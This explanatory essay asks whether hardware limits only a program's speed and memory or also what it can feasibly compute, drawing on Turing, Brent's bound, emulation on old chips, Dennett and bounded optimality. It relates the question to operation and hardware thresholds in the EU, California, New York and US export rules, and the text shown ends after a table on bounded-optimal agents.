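# Whether hardware changes only a program's speed or also what it can compute, and what follows for compute thresholds

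## Operations, speed and the rules that count them

A general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time. Computer scientists call such a computer a universal machine. An old laptop is one, and so is a hall full of the newest chips. Governments nevertheless use speed and quantity in their laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union and California count the arithmetic operations that go into an AI model, and the United States adds up the speed of the chips that data centers abroad let Chinese companies use. What do these rules limit, if a slow computer can run every program that a fast one can?

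People draw different conclusions from this equivalence. Some say that hardware changes only how long a program takes and how much memory it has, so a limit on hardware only causes delay. Others answer that a program that would take ten thousand years to finish is, in practice, one the machine cannot run. Still others point out that some computations consist of steps that have to wait for one another, so extra chips do little to speed them up. Which view is right matters for compute thresholds. "Compute" means computing capacity or an amount of calculation, and a compute threshold is a figure in a law or regulation at which some duty begins.

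### Work, depth and the clock

A program is a list of instructions. A processor carries them out in small steps, one after another, and memory stores the instructions, the data and the intermediate results. An AI chip contains thousands of small arithmetic units that run at the same time, and a data center links thousands of these chips. The time a program takes therefore depends heavily on how many of its steps can run at once.

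Painting a room shows the difference between work, depth and wall-clock time. The room has four walls, each wall needs two coats, and each coat takes one painter an hour. Only one painter fits at a wall, and the paint dries at once. The job takes eight hours of painting however many painters share it, and computer scientists call this total the work. Wall-clock time is the time from the start of the job to its end. It is eight hours for one painter, four for two, and two for four. Eight painters also need two hours, because four of them have no wall to paint and the second coat on each wall must follow the first. Those two hours are the depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

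Put as a formula, with W for the work, D for the depth and p for the number of processors, the running time T obeys two bounds:

T ≥ W / p and T ≥ D

Adding processors lowers the first bound but not the second. In the painted room, the two bounds are equal with four painters (8 / 4 = 2), and with more than four, the depth sets the limit.

The example also shows how one processor can do the work of many. The lone painter puts a first coat on each wall in turn, then a second coat on each, and the room ends up the same as if four painters had done it. Likewise, a single processor can carry out the steps of a thousand processors one at a time, as long as its memory can hold all the intermediate results. But a computer can be slower either because it has fewer processors or because each processor is slower. With fewer processors, only the steps that could have run in parallel take longer. With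 slower processors, as with a painter who takes two hours over a coat, every step takes longer, including those in the longest chain.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

AI developers measure work in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small quantities. The term is also used for totals, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten trillion trillion such operations. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because many authors write FLOPs for the total and FLOPS for the rate.

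The US executive order on AI of October 2023 used both. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its figures are history, but they make a convenient sum. A cluster that runs at exactly 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^26 FLOP in

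10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

which is about 11.6 days. Real clusters do not sustain their peak, and at half of it the same run takes 23 days. A cluster with a hundredth of the speed needs 10^8 seconds at peak, a little over three years, and arrives at the same total. The smaller cluster would have stayed far below the order's limit on speed while its owner crossed the limit on operations.

US export officials use a different measure of speed, Total Processing Performance or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) defines it as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. The factor of two is there because each step is a multiplication followed by an addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832.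 Dividing by 16 gives about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. The same chip can handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but its TPP stays the same because the shorter bit length cancels the higher rate. A plain count of operations treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations as equal. At 16 bits, the 10^20 FLOP/s of the old executive order is the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s.

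### Training, weights and inference

An AI model of the kind these rules target is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the search for useful values for them. The developer's computers run the model on a batch of examples, such as passages of text in which it must predict the next word. They measure the error, shift each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and move on to the next batch. Training compute is the total FLOP used in this process. The examples within a batch are like the walls of the painted room, since many chips can process them at once, and the successive adjustments are like the coats of paint, since each starts from the values the last one left.

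Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the file and enough memory to hold it can run the model on other machines without repeating the training. A slower cluster that performed exactly the same arithmetic in the same order would produce the same weights, only later. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made weights a controlled item in their own right under US export regulations. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on weights among the parts that officials formally removed in November 2026.

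Inference is running a trained model. Computers combine a user's question with the model's weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, producing an answer piece by piece. The FLOP used to do this are called inference compute. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the operations used in training, but a popular service produces a great many answers. A developer can also use more compute per answer by letting the model reason longer or by sampling many attempts and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the EU, US and UK regimes based on training compute and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

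### Rules that count operations

An operation threshold is a rule that takes effect at a total number of operations. The lowest current one is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer then has additional duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Because the law only presumes the risk, a developer can argue that a particular model does not pose it. Whether 10^25 FLOP picks out the right models is disputed. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which aims to make the rules simpler to apply. Ansari's survey, dated two months later, still lists the 10^25 presumption as in force.

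California's threshold is ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act defines a "frontier model" as one that has general outputs, suits a wide range of tasks, and was trained on broad data using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, a developer cannot leave arithmetic out of the count by moving it to integers.

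The California count also includes operations used after the first training run. Orrick lists fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own attempts) and other material modifications as part of the total. A developer who spends 6 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 6 × 10^25 on later training therefore has a frontier model, though neither stage would have been enough alone. The model's legal status is the same whether the two stages took a month or five years.

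Compute is only one of the California criteria. The duty to publish a "frontier AI framework" falls on what the statute calls large frontier developers, which must also have gross annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The framework must describe how the company identifies models that could cause catastrophic risks and what it does to reduce those risks. A company with lower revenue does not have this duty, even if its model is equally large. In the statute's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

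According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation who falls under the bill and replaced it with a yearly report in which the state's technology department recommends changes to the Legislature. On that account, California's threshold stays at 10^26 until the Legislature votes to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the definitions as due for annual updates, which could suggest that the threshold changes more easily than this.

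New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that it would be amended, so the number that applies to developers is the one in the amended text. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it is law but not yet in force.

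### Rules that count hardware

A hardware threshold depends on the speed, number or other properties of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, has used such thresholds for several years, at first for single chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the October 2023 rules placed a chip in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its "performance density" was at least 5.92.

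Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area. BIS added it because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips to do the work of one forbidden large chip. If a manufacturer cuts a design into four smaller chips, each has a quarter of the TPP but the same performance density.

The November 2026 rule extends the controls from chips to data centers. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in places such as Malaysia or Singapore. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies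 that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

"Aggregate" means that officials add up the TPP of all the chips in question. National Law Review puts the limit at 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200 chips. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Even running constantly at that peak speed, the chips would take about four years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Splitting the chips among several buildings does not help a company stay under the limit, because capacity counts across "linked data centers" that share workloads. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that this includes centers with only a digital link between them.

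This limit does not depend on whether the customer trains models or runs them. The only exclusion by type of program is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, and A&O Shearman notes that it does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. The November rule therefore applies to inference, which the operation thresholds do not address, because a chip has the same TPP whatever program it runs. The rule still has a wide gap. Chips in a data center inside the United States have not left the country, and National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover compute rented from such a center.

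The rule's legal basis is less settled than that of the EU or California thresholds. It is an interim final rule, so it binds while the agency is still collecting comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November 2026 and the comment period runs to 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether BIS has the authority to issue the rule. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill in Congress that would have extended its powers, apparently believing it needed them. A company could use this history to contest the rule.

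| Rule | Kind of threshold | Unit | Number | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operation | Total FLOP in training | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; additional duties for the developer | In force |
| California SB 53 | Operation | Integer or floating-point operations in training and later modification | 10^26 | Status as a frontier model; a published framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
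| New York RAISE Act | Operation | Operations in training | 10^26 in the bill of June 2025 | Safety duties for developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US export rule, § 744.24 | Hardware | Aggregate TPP | 12 million | License requirement for advanced chips going to the data center | Interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026 |

None of the thresholds in the table forbids a computation. In Europe and California, a developer who crosses the threshold takes on duties but may continue computing. The US federal threshold restricts the supply of chips, and BIS may still license a shipment because it reviews applications case by case.

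An operation threshold applies to total operations, which are speed multiplied by time, whereas the hardware threshold applies only to speed. A developer with old chips and ten years therefore crosses an operation threshold after the same number of operations as one with new chips and ten days. Under the November rule, a Chinese company that rents a little less than 12 million TPP can keep its programs running for as long as it pays the bill, no matter how many operations they perform in total.

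Neither kind of threshold measures depth, the number of steps that must run one after another. California's threshold treats two training runs of 10^26 FLOP the same, even if one is a long chain of small updates and the other a short chain of enormous ones. Aggregate TPP adds up the chips' peak speeds as though every chip were always busy, so doubling the number of identical chips doubles the total even if the program finishes no sooner.

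## The view that hardware changes only speed and memory

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares. The machine reads one square at a time. Its finite table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on the symbol it reads and its current state. Nobody has yet found a step-by-step procedure that such a machine cannot carry out, given enough tape. Turing also showed that one machine of this kind, called a universal machine, can do the work of any other. A user writes the other machine's table of rules on the tape as a string of symbols, followed by that machine's data. The universal machine then looks up those rules one at a time and changes the data as the other machine would have, so a new task requires changing only the tape.

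Fourteen years later, Turing (1950) argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that, "considerations of speed apart", engineers need not design different machines for different kinds of computing, because one digital computer with suitable programs can do them all. To show how little the machinery matters, he pointed to the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never finished, and which would have stored its numbers on wheels and cards. Turing estimated that it would have run about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer, which was slow even for 1950, but he still counted it as equivalent to the electronic machines. He added that a computer needs enough storage and speed to imitate another machine.

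The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds a bolder form of this view. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with the full range of human thought, to be fundamentally no more intelligent than people. Deutsch first argued that a brain can run any computable program, so "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity". Technology can increase both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it, or the technology behind it, to speed up their own thinking.

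Deutsch argues that humans and AGIs can think all the same thoughts, given enough time and memory. Even if some minds had a special part for love or mathematical insight, he says, it could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals would do the same job. He guesses that someone could in principle install a human mind in an ape's brain through intricate changes to its neurons, though he calls the idea highly immoral.

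Besides Turing's result, this argument about minds assumes that everything a brain does is computation, and that people can load new programs into a brain roughly as they load them into a laptop. Following a program is also different from understanding it. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person who worked through the rules of a Chinese conversation program by hand would still not understand Chinese. Deutsch could reply that he means a program running in the brain itself, with the extra memory attached. Computer science does not settle whether anyone can attach memory to a brain in this way, and Patel objected in the interview that people cannot expand their speed and memory so easily. Data centers do not have this difficulty, because their owners can add memory and load whatever program they like.

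Deutsch also limits what he means by "any" program. A person who will be dead in a century can have only so many conversations, and a brain could not solve some versions of the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) in the age of the universe. He attributes these limits to speed, so in his terms they do not contradict the claim.

On this view, the American limit on rented chips changes when a company's programs finish, but not which programs it can run.

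### One processor doing the work of many

Suppose p processors share a memory and each carries out one instruction at every tick of a common clock. A single processor can simulate them if its own memory has room for a record of each one's place in its program and the few numbers it is working on. For each of the p processors in turn, the simulating processor loads the record, carries out the next instruction, sets the result aside and saves the record. Then it copies all the results into the shared memory, which completes one tick of the parallel machine.

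The imitator has to hold the results back until every processor has had its turn to read, because writing one early could overwrite a number that another processor still needs. Suppose processor A copies cell 2 into cell 1 while processor B copies cell 1 into cell 2, so that the cells swap contents. If the imitator wrote A's result at once, B would read the new value in cell 1 instead of the original, and both cells would end up with the same value.

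To simulate one tick of p parallel processors, a single processor executes up to p instructions and does some bookkeeping. It therefore needs at most about pT steps to simulate a run of T ticks, and fewer if some of the processors were idle, because it can skip those. An hour's work for a thousand processors takes one processor about six weeks.

Most real cases lie between one processor and as many as the program could use. The Australian mathematician Richard Brent published a bound for these in 1974. With W for the work, D for the depth and T_p for the running time on p processors, it reads

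T_p ≤ D + (W − D) / p

The proof starts by sorting the operations into D levels so that each operation uses only results from earlier levels. If a level contains w operations, p processors finish it in w/p rounds, rounded up to a whole number, which is at most 1 + (w − 1)/p. Summing over all the levels gives a total of at most D + (W − D)/p rounds.

Adding up 1,024 numbers, for example, takes 1,023 additions, because each addition turns two numbers into one. If the processors add the numbers in pairs, the first level has 512 additions, the second has 256, and so on down to a single addition at the tenth level. So W = 1,023 and D = 10.

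| Processors | Brent's bound, in steps | Steps the pairing method takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 8 | 136.6 | 130 |
| 64 | 25.8 | 21 |
| 512 | 12.0 | 10 |

For 64 processors the bound is 10 + 1,013/64, or about 25.8, so 26 steps are always enough. The pairing method needs only 21, because the first three levels take eight, four and two rounds and the other seven take one round each. Using more than 512 processors does not reduce the number of steps further, since the ten levels must still run one after another. Many slow processors therefore cannot always replace one fast processor, although one processor can always do the work of many.

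The table overstates the speed of the larger machines because Brent's bound leaves out the time processors spend sending results to each other, which can be considerable in a real cluster. A company that replaced its cluster with a single chip would avoid this delay, so its programs might slow down by somewhat less than a factor of p, provided the chip had enough memory.

### Old computers running newer programs

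Hobbyists have tested the equivalence on very old hardware. In *Linux/4004*, Dmitry Grinberg describes booting Debian Linux, an operating system still in wide use, on an Intel 4004. Intel developed this chip for a calculator and released it in 1971, and it is usually considered the first commercial microprocessor. It has 2,300 transistors, handles four bits at a time and has no instructions for logical operations such as AND and OR.

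Grinberg ran Linux on the 4004 by writing an emulator, a program that imitates another processor instruction by instruction. It imitates the MIPS R3000, a 32-bit chip of the late 1980s that already had a version of Linux, so he did not have to rewrite Linux for the 4004. The 4004 fetches a MIPS instruction from memory, identifies it, and reproduces its effect with a long series of its own 4-bit operations. It looks up the results of the logical operations it lacks in tables. Turing's universal machine of 1936 works on the same principle, imitating another machine whose rules are written on its tape.

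The emulated computer is very slow. Grinberg calculates that it behaves like a MIPS machine with a clock of about 70 ticks a second. On his figures for the 4004's own speed, the chip runs roughly 1,200 of its own instructions for each MIPS instruction it emulates. Tom's Hardware's *Linux takes 4.76 days to boot on an ancient Intel 4004 CPU* reports that simply listing the files in a directory took 16 hours.

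The figure of 4.76 days seems to be a projection. Grinberg tested his code on a software model of the circuit board because a real trial took days. The figure is the last in a series of estimates for a 4004 at its rated speed of 740 kilohertz. The finished board runs the chip at 790 kilohertz, which should cut the time to about four and a half days. The first estimate was 8.9 days. Grinberg nearly halved it by improving the emulator and removing parts of Linux that the machine would never use, so how much a given chip slows a program depends a good deal on the programmer.

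He also replaced the usual program that sets up a Linux session with a small one of his own, because the usual one's password arithmetic would have taken months. The 4004 works with 440 bytes of memory from its own era, but Linux occupies up to 16 megabytes of modern memory chips, and the disk is an SD card. The standard for these cards requires a certain start-up command at least every 50 milliseconds. The 4004 could send one only about every 200 milliseconds, but the cards happened to work anyway. A stricter device would not have started, which is a first sign that deadlines are a problem for the view that hardware changes only speed and memory.

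Language models have run on old personal computers too. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a short program called llama2.c, which runs models built like Meta's Llama 2, and trained several tiny models on simple stories for it to run. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how the company adapted the program for a Pentium II computer. Yeo (2025) adapted it for DOS, the operating system of early PCs, and measured its speed on machines from the early 1990s to 2024. The table gives speeds in tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. The Pentium II row comes from EXO Labs and the other rows from Yeo.

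| Computer | Memory | Model with 260,000 weights | Model with 15 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486 DX-2, 66 MHz (1990s) | 32 MB | 2.08 | no figure |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz (1996) | 96 MB | 15.32 | 0.43 |
| Pentium II with Windows 98 | 128 MB | 39.31 | 1.03 |
| Ryzen 5 7600, 3.8 GHz (2024) | 128 GB | 927.27 | 15.95 |

On the smallest model, the 2024 desktop is about 450 times as fast as the 486. The true gap is wider, because DOS uses only one of the desktop's processor cores. The old computers do the same job as the new one, with the same weights, but take longer. However, they only run the models, which other computers had trained.

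Yeo reports no result for the larger model on the 486. He gives no reason, but a lack of memory would explain it. His program loads the whole file of weights before it starts, and each weight takes four bytes. The larger model's fifteen million weights therefore need 60 megabytes, and the 486 has 32 megabytes of memory.

EXO Labs also estimates that Llama 3.2 1B, a more capable model with about a billion weights, would run at 0.0093 tokens per second on the Pentium II. The company based this estimate on the disk's read speed and a timing of the part of the model that fits into memory, without running the full model. At that speed, each token would take about 108 seconds and a paragraph of a hundred tokens about three hours.

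### Memory is the main exception

Running a program for longer can make up for a slow processor but not for too little memory. A machine with n bits of memory, including its registers, can be in at most 2^n different states, since each extra bit doubles the number. If its next step depends only on its present state, with no new input or randomness, it must either stop within 2^n steps or return to an earlier state and repeat the same loop forever. For example, a three-bit counter runs from 0 to 7 and then returns to 0, so it never reaches 8 however long it runs.

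Turing estimated that the Manchester computer had about 2^165,000 states, a number with some 50,000 digits. No machine could ever pass through that many states, but in practice a program reaches the limit of memory much sooner, when its data do not fit. The Manchester computer's 165,000 bits are about 20 kilobytes, and even Karpathy's smallest model needs about a megabyte, fifty times as much.

The remedy is to add storage. Turing imagined a computer whose owner keeps supplying more as needed, so that it never runs out, though it has used only a finite amount at any moment. A disk gives a real computer more bits, but it is slower than main memory. On Grinberg's board, reading 512 bytes from the SD card takes a little over a second. At that rate, reading in a one-megabyte model would take more than half an hour. The Pentium II is so slow with the billion-weight model because it would have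 to fetch most of the weights from its disk again for every token.

A program also has to be able to use the memory a machine has. Yeo's 2024 desktop has 128 gigabytes, but under DOS it failed to load models of 42 and 110 million weights that a laptop from 2004 ran, and he suspects a bug. The 4004 can address only 4,096 bytes of program code, so Grinberg used a spare output pin to switch between two banks of code. A programmer can often remove limits like these without buying anything.

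How much memory does a long computation really need? Programmers often save memory by discarding an intermediate result and computing it again later. Until recently nobody knew a way to save much like this in every program. Then the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that whatever a multitape Turing machine computes in t steps, a machine with memory proportional to

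√(t log t)

can compute as well. A multitape Turing machine is the machine of 1936 with several tapes in place of one. The best earlier result, from the 1970s, needed memory proportional to t / log t. For a trillion steps the old formula gives about 25 billion and the new one about 6 million, with logarithms to base 2 and constant factors left out.

The proof divides the t-step run into blocks of b steps. A machine can reach only about b squares of each tape in b steps, so the outcome of a block depends on a few short stretches of tape as earlier blocks left them. Those blocks depend on still earlier ones, and the dependencies form a tree about t/b levels high, with the final block at its root. A machine could compute the root by recomputing each block whenever it needed the result. But if it kept one stretch of length b for every level, it would use b × t/b = t units of memory and save nothing.

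James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way around this problem for trees in general. Their method uses one working area over and over for all the levels, even while the area still contains other data, and needs only about log b extra units of memory per level. The total is then roughly

b + (t / b) × log b

which is smallest, up to a constant factor, when b is about √(t log t). Earlier researchers had taken it for granted that two pieces of data cannot occupy the same memory at once, according to Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025). Williams explained to the magazine why memory goes so much further than time: "You can reuse space, but you can't reuse time."

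The theorem does not help a company that is short of memory. In BLOG@CACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that the simulation does not keep to the original running time, and Quanta Magazine describes it as much slower and unlikely to have practical uses. It is slow because the calculation that Cook and Mertz's method does at each point of the tree grows exponentially with b. For a trillion steps, b is in the millions, so no computer would ever finish.

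The theorem also covers only working memory. It excludes the input, which sits in separate read-only storage. A language model's weights are part of the input, so the theorem does not reduce the space they need. The 486 would still need 60 megabytes of storage for the 15-million-weight model.

Williams's result is also limited in scope. Ordinary computers can jump to any address in memory, often one that depends on the data. Williams could extend his result to them only where the program can compute in advance which addresses it will use. In 2025 it was still unknown whether the result holds for all such computers. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, proved a matching result for circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logical operations. A circuit of s operations can be evaluated with about √(s log s) memory. Most of the arithmetic in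 a neural network follows a fixed pattern and probably falls within the cases that Williams and Shalunov cover, but saving memory this way takes exponential time, so it has no practical use.

The theorem still strengthens the view in principle. It means that, at least for these kinds of machine, the memory a computation needs grows far more slowly than the number of steps it takes, so a machine with modest memory can carry out more computations than people thought.

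The rules on compute hardly restrict memory, and TPP doesn't measure how much a chip can store. An H100 commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 758 H100s allowed under the American limit have about 60 terabytes in total. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes. Training it requires several times that, to hold the adjustments and intermediate results, but it would probably still fit. So memory, the main exception to the view, makes little difference to a company just below the limit, and the rule limits the company's computing speed instead.

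### The same model on different chips

People who run language models often find that the same weights and question produce different text on two kinds of chip. This looks like a counterexample to the view that hardware changes only speed and memory, since the answers should match if that view were true.

Part of the difference is deliberate. Most services choose each token partly at random, so answers vary between runs even on a single machine. Turing discussed computers with a random element, whose instructions might include throwing a die. If both machines use the same list of random numbers, this source of variation disappears.

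Smaller differences remain because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. The order in which it adds numbers can therefore change the result, although it wouldn't in ordinary addition. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

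The order in which a program adds numbers often depends on the hardware. To add up 1,024 numbers on 64 arithmetic units, a programmer might give each unit 16 numbers and then combine the 64 subtotals. With eight units, each would get 128. The groups are different, so rounding happens at different points in the sum. Some chips also round once after a multiplication followed by an addition, while others round after each operation. Even the same chip can give different results from one run to the next if its units add their subtotals in whatever order they finish.

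The errors usually go unnoticed because they are in the last digits. But a language model scores every possible next token, and occasionally the two best scores are almost equal. A tiny error can then change which is higher. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the texts from two machines may have little in common a few sentences later. In training, the errors carry over from one update to the next, and two clusters can end up with different weights from the same data.

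None of this lets one chip compute a function that another cannot. Rounding follows fixed rules, which the international standard IEEE 754 specifies to the last bit for the basic operations. A slower machine can follow the same rules in the same order. If it lacks the right kind of arithmetic, its programmer can build each floating-point operation from whole-number operations, just as Grinberg built logical operations from tables for the 4004. An exact emulator of the other chip therefore gives the same output, bit for bit.

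Exact emulation takes more steps, and the emulator's author has to know how the other chip groups and rounds its sums, which manufacturers do not always publish. Small differences can easily arise, as in Yeo's version of llama2.c. His compiler lacked the standard lower-precision versions of a few functions, such as the exponential, so his program computes them with more digits and then rounds. The last digit may therefore differ from what Karpathy's original program gives on a modern computer. Yeo could have removed the difference by writing his own matching versions of those functions, but that would have taken more work and might have made the program slower.

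## The view that too slow amounts to cannot

Some people argue that being able to do something means being able to do it within some time, and that speakers leave the time out only because everyone knows roughly what it is. By this standard, someone who would need four hundred years to translate a letter cannot translate it, even if looking up every word and grammar rule would produce the right text in the end. They apply the same standard to machines, so a machine that is too slow at a task cannot do it.

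One reason to accept this view is that ability is too easy to have when time and memory are unlimited. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, shows this with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. He assumes, generously, that a judge needs no more than 10^20 bits of conversation to decide. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable reply next to each. The table would be far too big for the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that looked up its replies there would pass. Anyone who thinks computers cannot pass the test therefore has to make a claim about the time, memory or length of program it would take.

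The same trick works for any task of limited length, so being possible in principle hardly distinguishes one such task from another. Deutsch would answer that he has already made an exception for speed and memory. The disagreement is then about whether that exception is minor or covers most of what people want to know about a machine.

### Dennett on fast thinking

The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the argument to minds in *Fast Thinking* (1987), a reply to Searle, who denied that running the right program could be enough for having a mind. Dennett thought it could, provided the program ran fast enough. He wrote that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to fend for itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex its brain.

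Dennett starts with a story about beings in a two-dimensional world. A skeptic had objected that they could not be intelligent, because not even five cells in a flat brain could all be connected to one another without two connections crossing. Dennett replies that signals can take turns at a crossing, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore compute anything a three-dimensional one can, but more slowly. A serial computer also loses speed when it imitates a brain, which has millions of channels working at once.

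Dennett then imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and built from beer cans and string. In one sense they "compute the same function", he says, but only the fast one can steer a body through the world. If the fast machine takes half a second to decide to step out of the way of a car, the slow one takes almost six days. Dennett thinks we could reasonably call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one.

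The obvious reply is that a slow mind is still a mind, because it goes through the same steps and reaches the same answers. Dennett grants that the answers are the same, and he also says that only relative speed matters. If everything in the environment happened a hundred times more slowly, a thinker could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. It follows that the beer-can machine would become a mind in a world that ran a million times slower, although nothing inside it had changed. Dennett could accept that, since he thinks having a mind is largely a matter of dealing with one's surroundings. People who think of a mind as a sequence of thoughts will find it hard to believe, but the machine is too slow to avoid the car whether or not it counts as a mind.

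Dennett's guesses about hardware are out of date. He was prepared to bet that only an organic brain could control really clever behavior in real time. He cited the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, a hundred thousand times more than the parallel computers of the day. Sejnowski doubted that existing electronic technology would close the gap, but a single H100 now performs about 10^15 operations per second. Dennett allowed that the estimate might be far too low if nerve cells compute with their individual molecules, but he called that idea highly speculative, and his argument about speed does not depend on it.

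### An agent is a program plus a machine

How can two machines compute the same function and yet differ in what they can do? The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian published definitions in 1995 that make this precise. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call anything that perceives and acts an agent, and divide time into ticks. An agent function gives the agent's action at each tick, based on everything it has perceived so far:

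f : O^t → A

Here O^t is the set of possible histories of perception up to tick t, and A is the set of possible actions, including doing nothing.

A physical agent consists of a program l and a machine M that runs it. In one tick the machine can carry out only so many instructions. If the program has not reached a decision by then, the agent does nothing in that tick, or continues what it was doing. Program and machine together therefore determine the agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(l, M). The functions that a given machine can produce, with any program that runs on it, are

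Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

Suppose a warning arrives at tick 1. A fast machine responds at tick 2, and a slow machine running the same program responds at tick 200. If only the final answer counts, the two compute the same function, as Dennett said. But their agent functions differ at tick 2, when one acts and the other does nothing. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, and feasible on a machine if some program for that machine returns it on time. If no program for the slow machine can respond by tick 2, the fast machine's agent function is not feasible on it. Turing's result about universal machines concerns only computability.

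Russell and Subramanian take chess as an example. A program could examine every line of play to the end of the game and choose a perfect move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. In a tournament it would lose on time without making a move. They therefore propose a standard that depends on the machine. A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program the same machine can run:

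l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

V is the expected value of what the agent achieves in the environments E. A slower machine usually has a different best program, so a slower agent can often still do a task, but less well. The main example is a machine that must read the zip code on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. An engineer with a slow processor would install a smaller neural network, which finishes in time but makes more mistakes.

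In one of their illustrations, an agent can choose among three procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and yields a decision of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second instead reduces the decision's value, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. The table shows what happens to this agent on slower machines, with either a deadline of ten seconds or a loss of 0.02 per second.

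| Speed of the machine | Value with a 10-second deadline | Value if each second costs 0.02 | Value if time does not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| A quarter | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| A tenth | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

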